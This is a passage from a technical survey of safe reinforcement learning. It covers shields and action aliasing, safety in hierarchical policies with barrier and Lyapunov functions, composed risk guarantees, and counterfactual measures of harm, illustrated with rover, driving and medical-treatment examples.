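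When the shield replaces an unsafe action, Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the executed action, and they discuss giving the proposed action either the same reward or a punishment. If the learner ranks three actions and all are unsafe, a single correction updates four estimates, one for each proposed action and one for the executed action. In their 15×9 grid with a moving opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and was not punished found the best path. Learners that were punished or submitted one action at a time learned worse paths. Punishment can therefore reduce the reward an agent earns even when the shield already guarantees safety.

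### When different proposals have the same result

A further problem with continuous actions is that different proposals can have the same result. Many shields project an unsafe action onto the closest safe one, as a control barrier function does. When the car is 19 metres from an obstacle and moving at 12 metres per second, the shield allows no acceleration above about $-3.1$ metres per second squared. Proposals of $2$, $0$ and $-3$ all become $-3.1$ and lead to the same next state and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

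It matters because many algorithms for continuous actions follow the slope of an estimated return. One neural network, the actor, proposes an action, and another, the critic, estimates the return that will follow. Training then shifts the actor's proposal in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Suppose braking at 4 would be best, but the actor proposes 0. An accurate critic gives every proposal above $-3.1$ the same value, so its slope there is zero and training doesn't change the proposal.

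The designer can also make the shield part of the policy. The critic then judges only executed actions, and the algorithm calculates how the executed action depends on the proposal. Suppose the critic correctly estimates that the return rises by 2 for each extra unit of braking at $-3.1$. By the chain rule, the slope for the actor is

$$\frac{d\,\text{return}}{d\,\text{proposal}}=\frac{d\,\text{return}}{d\,\text{executed}}\cdot\frac{d\,\text{executed}}{d\,\text{proposal}}=(-2)\cdot 0=0.$$

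The critic now has the right information, but the projection keeps it from reaching the actor. If the action also includes steering, the actor loses only the part of the slope perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, and it can still improve along the boundary. It loses more at a corner, where several limits apply at once.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the shield belongs to the environment or to the policy. They also prove that the choice makes no difference for some algorithms, which use a stochastic policy and a critic that rates only states, so every update is identical if training starts from the same networks. With a deterministic policy, the two designs can produce different results. The zero in the chain rule is exact when the shield is part of the policy. When the shield is part of the environment, the slope disappears only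 if the critic is accurate, and the critic's errors may leave enough slope for the actor to escape.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With a weight of 0.5, the car pays 13.0 for proposing $2$, about 4.8 for $0$ and only 0.005 for $-3$, so the actor again has a reason to brake harder. (A designer could also base the charge on the harm that the shield averted.) If the shield is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not remove the zero, so the algorithm has to apply the penalty directly to the actor. Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to do this:

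- An extra loss term uses only the present distance. It can bring an unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, but no further.
- A penalty critic, which is their own proposal, estimates all future penalties. It also accounts for actions that lead to more corrections later, and can move the proposal inside the safe set.

They tested these designs on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task with obstacles and a building's energy system, with seven training runs each. For the algorithm with a random policy, the two unmodified designs gave the same results, as the proof predicts. For the algorithm with a deterministic policy, treating the shield as part of the environment was clearly better on every task except the pendulum, where the other design was slightly better. Several runs with the shield inside the policy never converged.

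The remedies improved that design's results on all four tasks. On each task, at least one of the two matched or beat a reward penalty with the shield in the environment. However, this comparison used the best of four penalty weights for each method, and training with the shield inside the policy took 3 to 12 times as long. For the random policy, penalties helped a good deal on the pendulum and the quadrotor, but slightly reduced returns in the navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles. It therefore seems better to start with the shield in the environment and add a modest penalty if the agent learns poorly.

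### Does a shield speed up learning?

A shield can keep the learner from spending time on actions that end in failure. Pranger and Könighofer give an example using MiniGridSafe, which adds slippery tiles and moving opponents to a popular set of grid worlds. They trained agents with and without pre-shields in two environments and averaged the results over five runs.

In the first environment, the agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava, with a 10% chance on each tile of sliding in the direction of the tilt. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and $-1$ in the lava. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the second environment, an opponent patrolled the grid, and the shield allowed no risk of being caught. The shielded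 agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent and kept earning low rewards.

These conditions favour a shield. The software generated each shield's model directly from the environment, so the model matched the environment exactly, and the software can currently handle only small state spaces. In the second task, as in the two-drone demonstration by Koenighofer and colleagues, the shield also took over the hardest part.

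Oh and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the task. Their rollout-based filter sped up learning substantially in the circle task, where driving faster earns more reward but also brings the car closer to hitting the wall. It helped much less in the goal task, where the shortest route was often safe. In the circle task, the filtered learner also reached a higher final return than the unfiltered one. The theorem does not predict this, since an unfiltered learner could in principle find the same safe policy. The filter probably helped by keeping the training data focused on useful driving.

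A shield can also slow learning. Some of Markgraf and colleagues' training runs, for example, failed to converge. A shield may also wrongly block safe actions, as happened in one of Waga and colleagues' grids, and this can keep the agent from finding the best route. Pranger and Könighofer warn that a post-shield may bias the learning signal whenever it corrects an action. A pre-shield avoids this problem.

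### Does the agent learn to be safe?

One objection to shielding is that the agent never has to learn safety for itself. In the credit example, the drone still proposes east at 2B after two corrections under three of the four rules, so it would fly towards the building if the shield failed for a single step. A pre-shield does not solve this, because the learner never tries the blocked actions and so gets no experience that would lower its estimates of them.

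Oh and colleagues would answer that the policy does not need to be safe alone, since the designer deploys it together with the filter. Training them together also addresses a problem they cite from earlier work, where a policy designed without regard to its filter kept proposing unsafe actions and the system swung back and forth between the policy's actions and the filter's corrections. If the filter is present during training, this wasted movement lowers the learner's reward, so the learner can learn to avoid it. The answer is sound as long as the shield works, but a wrong model or a faulty sensor can disable the shield exactly when a policy that depends on it is most dangerous.

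A designer can reduce this dependence by punishing the agent for proposing unsafe actions, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still propose them, so the shield has to stay on. Carr and colleagues' agents, by contrast, stayed safe after the researchers switched the shields off. This can happen when the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the agent away from danger, but it isn't guaranteed otherwise. Pranger and Könighofer don't report testing their agents without shields.

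An agent trained without a shield can also learn an unsafe policy, as the agent that kept falling into the lava did. In a simulator, a designer can measure how much a policy depends on the shield by switching the shield off and counting violations. On a real machine with a post-shield, the designer can leave the shield on and count how often it corrects the trained policy. A low count suggests that the policy depends little on the shield, but only in the situations the agent has encountered.

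## How is safety divided between levels of control?

A shield checks one action at a time, but some dangerous decisions affect many later actions. Once the rover has turned onto the icy shortcut, its shield can only brake and make corrections. The rover could have chosen a safer route earlier, at the junction. In a hierarchy, the high-level policy makes that choice. The designer must decide which dangers each level should prevent, and how to keep the agent safe when control passes from one low-level policy to another.

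### Decisions that last several steps

The standard building block is the option, a low-level policy with one rule for when it may start and another for when it stops. For the rover, "drive to the next junction" could be an option that starts at one junction and stops at the next. The high-level policy picks an option, waits until it stops, and picks again. Its problem is a semi-Markov decision process, where a single decision can last any number of steps $k$. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, give the value of starting option $z$ in state $s$ as

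$$Q(s,z)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,z,k)+\gamma^{k}\,V(s')\big],$$

where $R(s,z,k)$ is the reward collected while the option runs, $s'$ is the state where it stops, and $V(s')$ is the value of carrying on from there. The difference from the ordinary equation is the exponent $k$, which makes the future count for less after a long option than after a short one.

Suppose the next junction is worth 10 units, there is no reward on the way, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. A fast policy gets there in 20 steps, so choosing it is worth $0.99^{20}\times10=8.18$. A cautious policy takes 40 steps and is worth 6.69.

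Options make long tasks easier to learn, since a 500-step trip takes only 25 high-level decisions if each option lasts 20 steps. But the high-level policy doesn't choose again until the current option ends. If an obstacle appears at the option's third step, the low-level policy has to respond to it, or a separate rule has to stop the option early.

### Learning when to be cautious

The simplest safe hierarchy has two options, a fast policy and a cautious one, and the high-level policy learns from reward which to use where. Suppose the fast policy crashes with probability $p$ before the next junction, and a crash ends the trip with no further reward. The fast policy is then worth $8.18\,(1-p)$, so the high-level policy learns to prefer the cautious one only when $p$ exceeds 18%. If a crash also carries a 100-point penalty, applied at the end of the stretch, this threshold falls to 1.7%. With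 the same penalty, the threshold would be 3.0% if the cautious policy needed 60 steps instead of 40.

A shield with a 1% threshold would hand over at 1% in all three cases. Recovery RL also compares an estimated risk with a fixed threshold. A learned switch instead hands over at a level of risk that depends on the rewards, and this level is higher when caution takes longer. The learned switch is therefore a form of penalty method, and the learner has to experience some crashes before it learns where the fast policy is dangerous.

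A learned switch can act earlier than a shield. Model predictive shielding brakes only at the last safe moment, whereas a high-level policy that has learned about the ice can choose the slow policy at the junction and avoid hard braking. It can also respond to dangers that the shield's model leaves out, as long as they affect the reward. A designer can combine the two by letting the high-level policy choose freely and adding a shield that can interrupt either option at any step. The shield then provides the safety guarantee, and the learned switch reduces how often the shield has to intervene.

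Someone also has to supply the policies to switch between. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) criticizes a hierarchical method for urban driving by Lee, Jung and Seo because it relies on options that an expert has to write for each environment.

### When a safe plan leads to a collision

In many hierarchies, the high-level policy proposes a subgoal, such as a point a few metres ahead, and a single low-level policy learns to reach whatever subgoal it receives. Keeping the subgoals away from obstacles is not enough to prevent collisions. *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) gives the example of a robot that strays from a clear planned path and hits an obstacle. The high-level policy therefore needs to account for how far the low-level policy can stray from the path.

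Their answer is a Lyapunov function, a standard tool for proving that a controller settles at its target. With $x$ as the robot's state relative to the subgoal, the function $V$ must satisfy

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0\ \text{ for } x\neq0,\qquad V(x_{t+1})<V(x_t).$$

(Here $V$ measures distance from the target, not reward.) Since $V$ falls at every step, a robot that starts where $V$ is below some level $C$ stays in that region until it reaches the subgoal. If the region contains no obstacle, the robot can't hit one on the way.

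Suppose the rover's $V$ is its distance to the subgoal in metres plus its speed in metres per second. At 2 metres from the subgoal and 3 metres per second, $V$ is 5, so the rover may overshoot but will never be more than 5 metres from the subgoal. If an obstacle is 4 metres beyond the subgoal, the planner can't rule out a collision. It can slow the rover to below 2 metres per second first, or choose another subgoal.

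In *HiSaRL*, a neural network learns $V$ without a model of the robot. The planner uses the learned $V$ to search for a path, and a shield uses it while the robot moves. Xiong and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of each of four tasks (flight, a sweeping robot, merging into a lane and changing lanes) and report significantly fewer violations than for the same kind of hierarchy without this protection. The safety argument requires $V$ to fall from every state in the region, but a network trained on examples may fail to meet this condition in states it has not seen.

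Another approach corrects the low-level actions but not the subgoals. Safe HIRO, a 2022 method by Roza and colleagues, adds a safety layer to a hierarchy that generates subgoals. According to Gorbov and colleagues, the layer can only learn from a cost that changes smoothly, such as one based on the distance to a wall, and not from a cost that is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. The method also does not check whether the subgoals are safe, so the high-level policy can keep sending the robot towards places that the safety layer stops it from entering.

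### Skills with barrier functions

Ahmad and colleagues place a hard safety constraint at the lower level of a system with many vehicles. Each vehicle has a set of skills, which are options with safety constraints. The vehicles train their high-level policy together to improve traffic flow, but after training each one chooses its skills based on its own observations. When one vehicle finishes a skill, it picks another while the rest continue with theirs.

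The low-level policy solves a small optimisation problem at every step. A control barrier function for each neighbouring vehicle and road edge sets strict limits on the actions. A Lyapunov condition steers the vehicle towards the end state of its skill, but the optimisation can relax this condition for a penalty. When the two conflict, the vehicle can therefore delay its skill to stay within the safety limits. A neural network learns the settings of the optimisation, such as how strongly to weigh effort and how early to react to a neighbour.

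They tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on five kinds of road with 15 to 40 vehicles. Vehicles that crashed or left the road counted as failures. The table shows the share of vehicles that reached their destinations. It also includes results from two of the tests in which the researchers removed part of the method.

| Road | Best of four rival methods | Full method | Skills chosen at random | No barrier functions |
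|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48% | 99% | 94% | 0% |
| Intersection | 73% | 97% | 86% | 14% |
| Roundabout | 85% | 99% | 68% | 0% |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 65% | 0% |
| Tollgate | 11% | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The competing methods had trained for more than three times as many iterations, and on over 2,000 hours of individual driving experience. Weighting their safety penalties five or ten times as heavily at the bottleneck did not consistently improve their results. They had no barrier functions, however, and so lacked the knowledge of vehicle motion that those functions contain. The last two columns suggest that this knowledge accounts for most of the advantage over them. With barrier functions and randomly chosen skills, most vehicles still arrived, whereas a learned high-level policy without barrier functions almost always failed. Learning which skill to use made a large difference only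 at the roundabout and the bottleneck, and a smaller one at the intersection.

Ahmad and colleagues prove that the vehicles stay safe during and after training, assuming the equations of motion are right. The experiments used an approximate model of the vehicles, which may explain why the success rate was 97% rather than 100%. Some failures may also not have been collisions, since the simulator removes vehicles that get stuck.

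### Checking subgoals and steps in imagination

Barrier functions require equations of motion. ITES, a method by Gorbov and colleagues, instead learns everything from experience and applies safety terms at both levels. It trains a cost model to estimate the probability that a nearby position is safe, and a world model of eight neural networks to predict the next state. Every 10 or 20 steps, depending on the task, the high-level policy proposes a subgoal. Its training rewards progress on the task, reachable subgoals, and positions that the cost model predicts to be safe.

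The low-level policy gets more reward the closer it stays to the subgoal. During training, the world model also simulates the policy driving towards the subgoal for a random number of steps, and the cost model rates the safety of the final state. Gorbov and colleagues tried adding up the ratings of all the simulated steps, but this made training less stable and the agent less safe. With a random stopping point, the training signal equals the average safety of the simulated path, which can hide a brief danger. If one simulated state out of 19 is a certain collision and the rest are safe, the average safety is still about 95%.

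The main tests used a four-legged robot in two mazes and a robot arm that had to push an object to a target without taking it through a hazardous zone. In the mazes, every step too close to a wall had a cost of 1. Each task had a limit on the average total cost of an episode. The table compares ITES with the most successful method without a hierarchy and with SafeDreamer, a leading method that also uses a world model.

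| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success | Cost | Best without hierarchy: success | Cost | SafeDreamer: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38% | 83.6 | 0% | 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5% | 154 | 0% | 216.3 |
| Pushing arm | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5% | 54.7 | 0% | 6.7 |

The methods without a hierarchy were rewarded for being near the goal, so they didn't learn to move away from it to get around a wall. Several had low costs in the C-shaped maze mainly because the robot stayed where it was. A fairer comparison is with a hierarchical method that Gorbov and colleagues built, which had an adjustable penalty weight at the high level but no imagined rollouts. In the C-shaped maze, it reached the goal about as often as ITES, but ITES had 42% lower costs.

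They also removed one safety term at a time. Most of the reduction in cost came from safe subgoals, and the low-level term lowered the cost further. Without the low-level term, costs varied more from run to run, because the robot could break the rule on its way to a safe subgoal.

These costs are averages, so limits on them have the same weaknesses as any limit on an average. In the W-shaped maze, the robot met its limit while spending more than a third of an episode's 500 steps too close to a wall. The paper claims that ITES met the limit consistently across its five runs, but in the C-shaped maze it reports a mean of 15.2 with a spread of 17.3. If that spread is the standard deviation between runs, at least one run must have exceeded 25. ITES also starts with 30,000 random steps, after which the cost model detects only 20–30% of the hazardous states in this maze. ITES is therefore better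 suited to training in simulation than to training a robot that must not crash while it learns.

Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with Safe HIRO on one task, in which a simulated car had to drive fast and straight between two boundaries. ITES received a reward of 750 and Safe HIRO received 216. Safe HIRO had the better safety score ($-480$ against $-229$, where lower is safer), probably because its cost included the distance to the boundaries. ITES did not have this information, but it never entered the dangerous zone either.

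### Adding up the risk

Suppose a route has five subgoals, and the rover fails at each with probability 0.02. The route fails only if one of its subgoals does, so the total risk is at most the sum:

$$5\times0.02=0.10.$$

This limit holds even if the failures are related, for instance because the whole route is icy. If they are independent, the total is

$$1-0.98^5\approx0.096.$$

The total risk also cannot exceed 9.6% if the risk at each subgoal is at most 2% from every state where the previous option can end. With 50 subgoals at the same risk and independent failures, the total would be 64%. Keeping it to 10% would require a risk of at most 0.2% at each subgoal.

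The designer does not have to split the risk evenly. If one of the five subgoals lies across an icy bridge, it could receive 6% and the other four 1% each. As with the drone's risk budget, the high-level policy must not reclaim a subgoal's share after the rover has survived that subgoal's risk. If chance decides which of two subgoals comes next, the policy must set the budget for both in advance.

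*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Neary, Verginis and colleagues, uses for its high-level planning a parametric Markov decision process, in which some probabilities are left as unknowns. If these unknowns are the success probabilities of the subtasks, then before any policies are trained, a planner can work out how reliable each subtask has to be.

Methods that limit cost instead of risk also have to divide the total allowed cost among decisions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems* (Pankayaraj and Varakantham, 2023) uses backward value functions, which estimate the cost the agent has accumulated by the time it reaches a state, and proves that this approach remains valid with several levels of decision-making. The method in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lu,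 Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) can limit the average cost of the worst outcomes instead of the overall average, and the limit can be changed without retraining.

Testing each subgoal separately can take more trials than testing complete trips. To conclude with 95% confidence that all five risks are at most 0.02, a designer who divides the permitted error evenly needs 228 trials of each subgoal without a failure, or 1,140 trials. Testing the 10% limit directly with the same confidence would take only 29 complete trips without a failure. Separate tests become worthwhile when the designer can reuse the low-level policies on many routes.

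### Composing proofs

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025), in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*, turn this kind of reuse into a method. In their main example, a robot delivers packages in a warehouse with forklifts and workers. The designer can easily draw a map of how the rooms connect, but can't model everything that moves inside them. The method therefore uses reinforcement learning within each room and a planner on the map:

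1. For each room and each exit, a low-level policy learns to leave by that exit without entering a bad state.
2. During this training, the program also learns a small, finite model of the room.
3. From simulations, it calculates a statistical bound on how far the small model differs from the real room.
4. The planner uses the small models to choose an exit for each room, maximising the chance of reaching the target.

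The planner's problem grows with the size of the map but does not depend on the size of the rooms. The planner multiplies the success probabilities of the rooms along each route. A route through three rooms with probabilities of 0.98 each has a product of 0.94, and a route through two rooms with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.90 has a product of 0.88, so the planner chooses the three-room route.

However, the values in the proofs are discounted, so they also depend on how long the robot takes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a room that the robot always crosses safely in 40 steps has a value of 0.67. A room that it crosses in 20 steps with a 10% risk of failure has a value of 0.74, so the planner would choose the riskier room. The values become true probabilities only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

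Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in rooms from the video game Doom, both with moving opponents. They report a high probability of success and predictions close to the values they observed. A standard learner without a hierarchy struggled with the same tasks. An earlier draft of the paper gives more detail on the grid world. The researchers trained four policies instead of 36 for nine similar rooms with four exits each. With 11 opponents, the robot reached its target in 55% of test runs if it could not survive a hit, and in 70% if it started with three lives. The same policies succeeded in about half of the runs on a 25-room map, but in only 3% on a 49-room map with 47 opponents.

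The draft also shows how weak the formal bound can be. The measured differences between the small models and the real rooms ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound on the error in the predicted value is this difference divided by $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01, and by a fraction that reflects how often episodes end. This makes the bound at least 48, even though the value itself lies between 0 and 1. The theorem is correct, but it gave no useful information about safety for these models, so the evidence for safety came from the test runs.

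*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* instead trains each low-level policy together with a certificate, a function that proves a minimum probability of reaching the subgoal while avoiding danger. It then combines these certificates into one for the whole task. Delgrange and colleagues point out that this method requires knowing the system's dynamics in advance, whereas theirs requires only a simulator.

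### Where one policy hands over to the next

A hierarchy can fail even if every low-level policy works as intended, because the high-level policy may choose a subgoal that the low-level policy can't reach. Gorbov and colleagues found this problem when they used their cost model alone. The high-level policy could choose positions directly behind an obstacle, which were safe but forced the low-level policy to find a long way round. The researchers added a critic that estimates the cost of the rest of the episode if the high-level policy picks a given subgoal, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of this estimate in training. This discourages unreachable subgoals if trying to reach them tends to incur a high cost, but it doesn't guarantee that the high-level policy avoids them. Ahmad and colleagues put a time limit on every skill, so a vehicle that can't finish one will eventually choose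 another. In Delgrange and colleagues' method, a policy that often fails to leave by the intended exit has a low value, and the planner avoids it if there is a better route.

An option can also succeed but leave the agent where the next one is unsafe to start. For Xiong and colleagues' robot, a subgoal is safe only if the robot is already inside an obstacle-free region around that subgoal, so a planner can check each handover in advance. Ahmad and colleagues' vehicles obey the same barrier constraints during every skill, so the constraints still hold wherever one skill ends, and the next can start. But each new vehicle that comes into view adds a constraint, and the proof assumes that this constraint already holds at that moment. The proof therefore doesn't cover a car that needs 14.4 metres to stop when a stationary vehicle first appears 10 metres ahead.

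In the warehouse, the same policy may be safe if the robot enters a room from the west and dangerous if it enters from the north. The planner therefore has to remember which room the robot came from, and Delgrange and colleagues prove that it needs no other memory. The robot may also enter a room from different positions in use than in training, because its entry position depends on the policy in the previous room. Their draft corrects for this by raising the largest ratio between the two sets of entry probabilities to the power of the number of states. With a ratio of only 1.1 and 100 states, the correction multiplies the error by almost 14,000. In practice, the designer has to train each policy from all the positions where the robot is likely to enter.

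Adding a shield to the low-level policies can cause a similar problem. Delgrange and colleagues warn that a shield that interferes with a trained policy may invalidate the policy's guarantees. Suppose a policy leaves a room safely in 98% of trials, and a designer then adds a shield that stops the robot whenever a forklift is near. The robot may collide less often but wait forever at a busy doorway, and the planner would still use the 98% figure. The designer should train the policy with the shield in place, or at least measure its success rate again.

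## What does it mean for an action to cause harm?

The constraints described so far count every violation the same way. A rover that hits a parked bicycle because it was driving too fast receives a cost of 1, and so does a rover that another vehicle pushes into the bicycle. To separate the two cases, a designer has to work out whether a cautious default policy would have avoided the damage. This requires a model that can replay the same situation with a different action.

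### Structural causal models

In a structural causal model, a function computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise variable. The noise represents everything the model leaves out, such as the exact state of the ice. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise, so once the noise is fixed, the action determines everything else.

Suppose a rover can cross an icy stretch fast or slowly, and slow driving is its default policy. The noise is the grip of the ice, which the rover can't measure and which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A fast rover crashes if the grip is below 0.05, and a slow one crashes if it is below 0.01. The crash rates are therefore 5% and 1%. One day the rover drives fast and crashes. Finding out whether it would have crashed at low speed takes three steps:

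1. Infer the noise from what happened. The crash shows that the grip was below 0.05, and every value up to 0.05 is equally likely.
2. Change the action from fast to slow, and keep everything else, including what the first step revealed about the grip.
3. Recompute the outcome. The slow rover crashes only if the grip is below 0.01, which now has a probability of $0.01/0.05$, or 20%.

So there is an 80% chance that slow driving would have prevented this crash. Skipping the first step and using the ordinary crash rate for slow driving would give 99%. That is too high, because the crash is evidence of bad ice, which is dangerous even for a slow rover.

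### Harm measured against a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build a measure of harm on this kind of inference. They start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. "Without it" is vague, so they compare the action $a$ with a specific default action $\bar a$. Let $x$ be the circumstances, $y$ the outcome that occurred and $U$ the utility, a number for how good things are for the person affected. The harm is

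$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome that the default would have produced with the same noise. The formula takes each outcome $y^*$ that the default might have led to, measures how much better it would have been, and averages these differences. If a safe crossing has a utility of 1 and a crash 0, the harm of the rover's crash is 0.8. Before the trip, the expected harm of driving fast is $0.05\times0.8=0.04$. (The definition covers a single action, and harm over many time steps requires further choices.)

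The maximum in the formula stops a good outcome in one case from cancelling damage in another. Benefit is defined symmetrically, and Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make the agent more averse to harm, they subtract $\lambda h$ from the utility, where $\lambda$ is a positive weight. The agent then accepts a unit of harm only for at least $1+\lambda$ units of benefit.

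The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, but the researchers say doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

In their model, each patient has three independent traits. Half of the patients are robust and would survive without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Anyone who dies after treatment 1 is resistant and not robust, and would have died anyway, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is zero. Anyone who dies after treatment 2 is allergic, but half of the allergic patients are robust and would have lived without it, so its expected harm is $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. Treatment 2 also saves more people who would have died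 (40% of patients against 30%), which is why the survival rates are equal. With any positive $\lambda$, the agent chooses treatment 1.

People disagree about whether this difference should affect decisions. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, describe a dispute in precision medicine in which Dawid and Senn defend treating a patient whenever the average effect is positive (the case $\lambda=0$), while Mueller and Pearl want to give the probability of harm more weight than the probability of benefit. The mathematics can separate deaths that a treatment causes from deaths that the disease causes, but people have to decide whether one kind is worse.

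### Why outcome statistics are not enough

Rewards, safety costs and risk penalties depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome that occurred. Richens and colleagues call such measures factual, and argue that in some cases no factual measure can identify the harmful action.

Suppose two treatments, A and B, each kill 20% of patients, and half of untreated patients die. Half of the patients A kills would have lived without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1. In one hospital, B kills only patients who would have died anyway, so its harm is zero. In another, B kills only patients who would have lived, so its harm is 0.2. The death rates are the same in both hospitals, so a measure based only on actual outcomes must rank A and B the same way in both. But A is the needlessly harmful choice in the first hospital and B is in the second, so a measure that prefers either treatment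 will make the wrong choice in one of them.

Their theorem generalises this. For any factual objective, there is a changed environment in which maximising it can lead to a strictly harmful action, meaning that some alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Retraining the agent in the new environment does not help. The theorem assumes the following:

- There are at least two actions besides the default, and outcomes matter enough that no action is better than another regardless of how each turns out.
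- The change affects how outcomes depend on actions, while the objective, the utility and the default stay the same.
- No hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

The theorem shows that a bad environment exists, but not how likely it is. The proof also assumes that the agent has only two options. Without that assumption, an objective that rewarded only the default action would be an exception to the theorem, because the default never does harm compared with itself. An agent with this objective would never do anything else, though. The result is a good reason to distrust a hand-tuned penalty once conditions change, but it doesn't show that the penalty fails in the environment the designer tuned it for.

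Richens and colleagues also show how harm differs from risk. Alice has an investment with an expected return of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. Her automated assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return \$80, or make a trade that adds a guaranteed \$10. An assistant that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return rescales or cancels the investment instead of making the trade, whatever the multiple, because it penalizes the market's variance as if the assistant had caused it. An assistant that avoids harm, with Alice's untouched investment as the default, makes the trade if $\lambda$ is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies her stake by 20.

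### Harm measured against a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, replace the default action with a default utility $d$, the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The outcome has a utility below $d$.
- The action, rather than some available alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

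For "caused" they use a definition by Halpern. Change the action, and if necessary hold some other variables at the values they actually had. If the outcome then changes, the action was a cause. In their quantitative version, the amount of harm is

$$\max\{0,\;\min(d,\,u')-u\},$$

where $u$ is the actual utility and $u'$ is the utility under the alternative. If there are several alternatives, they take the one that gives the largest harm. An agent that could not have done any better causes no harm, even if the outcome is below $d$.

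Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default utility and consider all the options together, which changes the numbers for the two treatments. Of the 20% who die after treatment 1, four fifths would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. Treatment 2 harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those whom the disease would have killed. Giving no treatment harms 46%, because 92% of the patients who die untreated would have survived at least one of the treatments.

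| Choice | Deaths | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, compared with being cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object to the zero in the first row, since a doctor who wanted only to minimise harm could refuse to treat anyone. Richens and colleagues' agent would not do this at moderate weights, because its objective still includes the patient's survival. If treatment 2 were the only one available, the agent would use it as long as $\lambda$ was below 3. But the objection does apply to a strict limit, because a rule that allowed no harm would forbid treatment 2 even if the only alternative were to let half the patients die.

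Richens and colleagues reply that the 16% is misleading because medicine usually describes a drug's harms by comparison with a placebo. By that standard, a drug that works less well than another for some patients benefits them less, which is different from harming them. They also point out that Beckers and colleagues' definition is hard to compute because it requires searching through alternative actions and sets of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for this search. That seems doubtful for a rover that chooses its speed and steering from a continuous range. Comparing its action with one default action is much easier.

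### When something else would have caused the same damage

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice had not. Compared with a default of not stealing, Alice's theft leaves Bob no worse off, so the formula gives zero harm. Yet most people would say she harmed him.

By Beckers and colleagues' definition, Alice caused Bob's loss. Eve did not in fact steal the clubs, and if we hold that fixed and remove Alice's theft, Bob keeps them. Richens and colleagues reach the same answer with a second version of their measure, which counts only effects along chosen causal paths. Here they leave out the path from Alice's action through Eve's.

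Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to choose paths can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues answer that people's judgments differ between cases with the same causal structure, so no single formula can match them all. In one case, a thief takes \$1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking \$2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Richens and colleagues see harm in the theft, because the relevant question there is what the thief did directly, but not in the shooting, because the point of that act was to prevent something worse.

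They also give a case where holding variables fixed goes wrong. A soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. If his officer tries to rescue him, the first sniper will shoot the soldier, and if the officer stays on the bank, the second will. The officer stays and the soldier dies. Beckers and colleagues' definition allows us to hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, although nothing he could have done would have saved him.

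A designer faces the same choice in advance. If a rover crushes a bicycle that a sliding van would have crushed a second later, the harm is zero under the basic measure. To count this as harm by the rover, the designer has to leave out the causal path through the van.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a related case in which an autonomous car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, but its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, though less badly than the collision would have. The car did Bob no harm if the default is doing nothing. It did harm him if the default utility is that of being uninjured, but Beckers and colleagues do not count this as "strict" harm because the alternative was worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes an alert as a possible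 action, the car strictly harmed him. Whether the car strictly harmed Bob therefore depends partly on which actions the designer includes in the model.

### Failing to help

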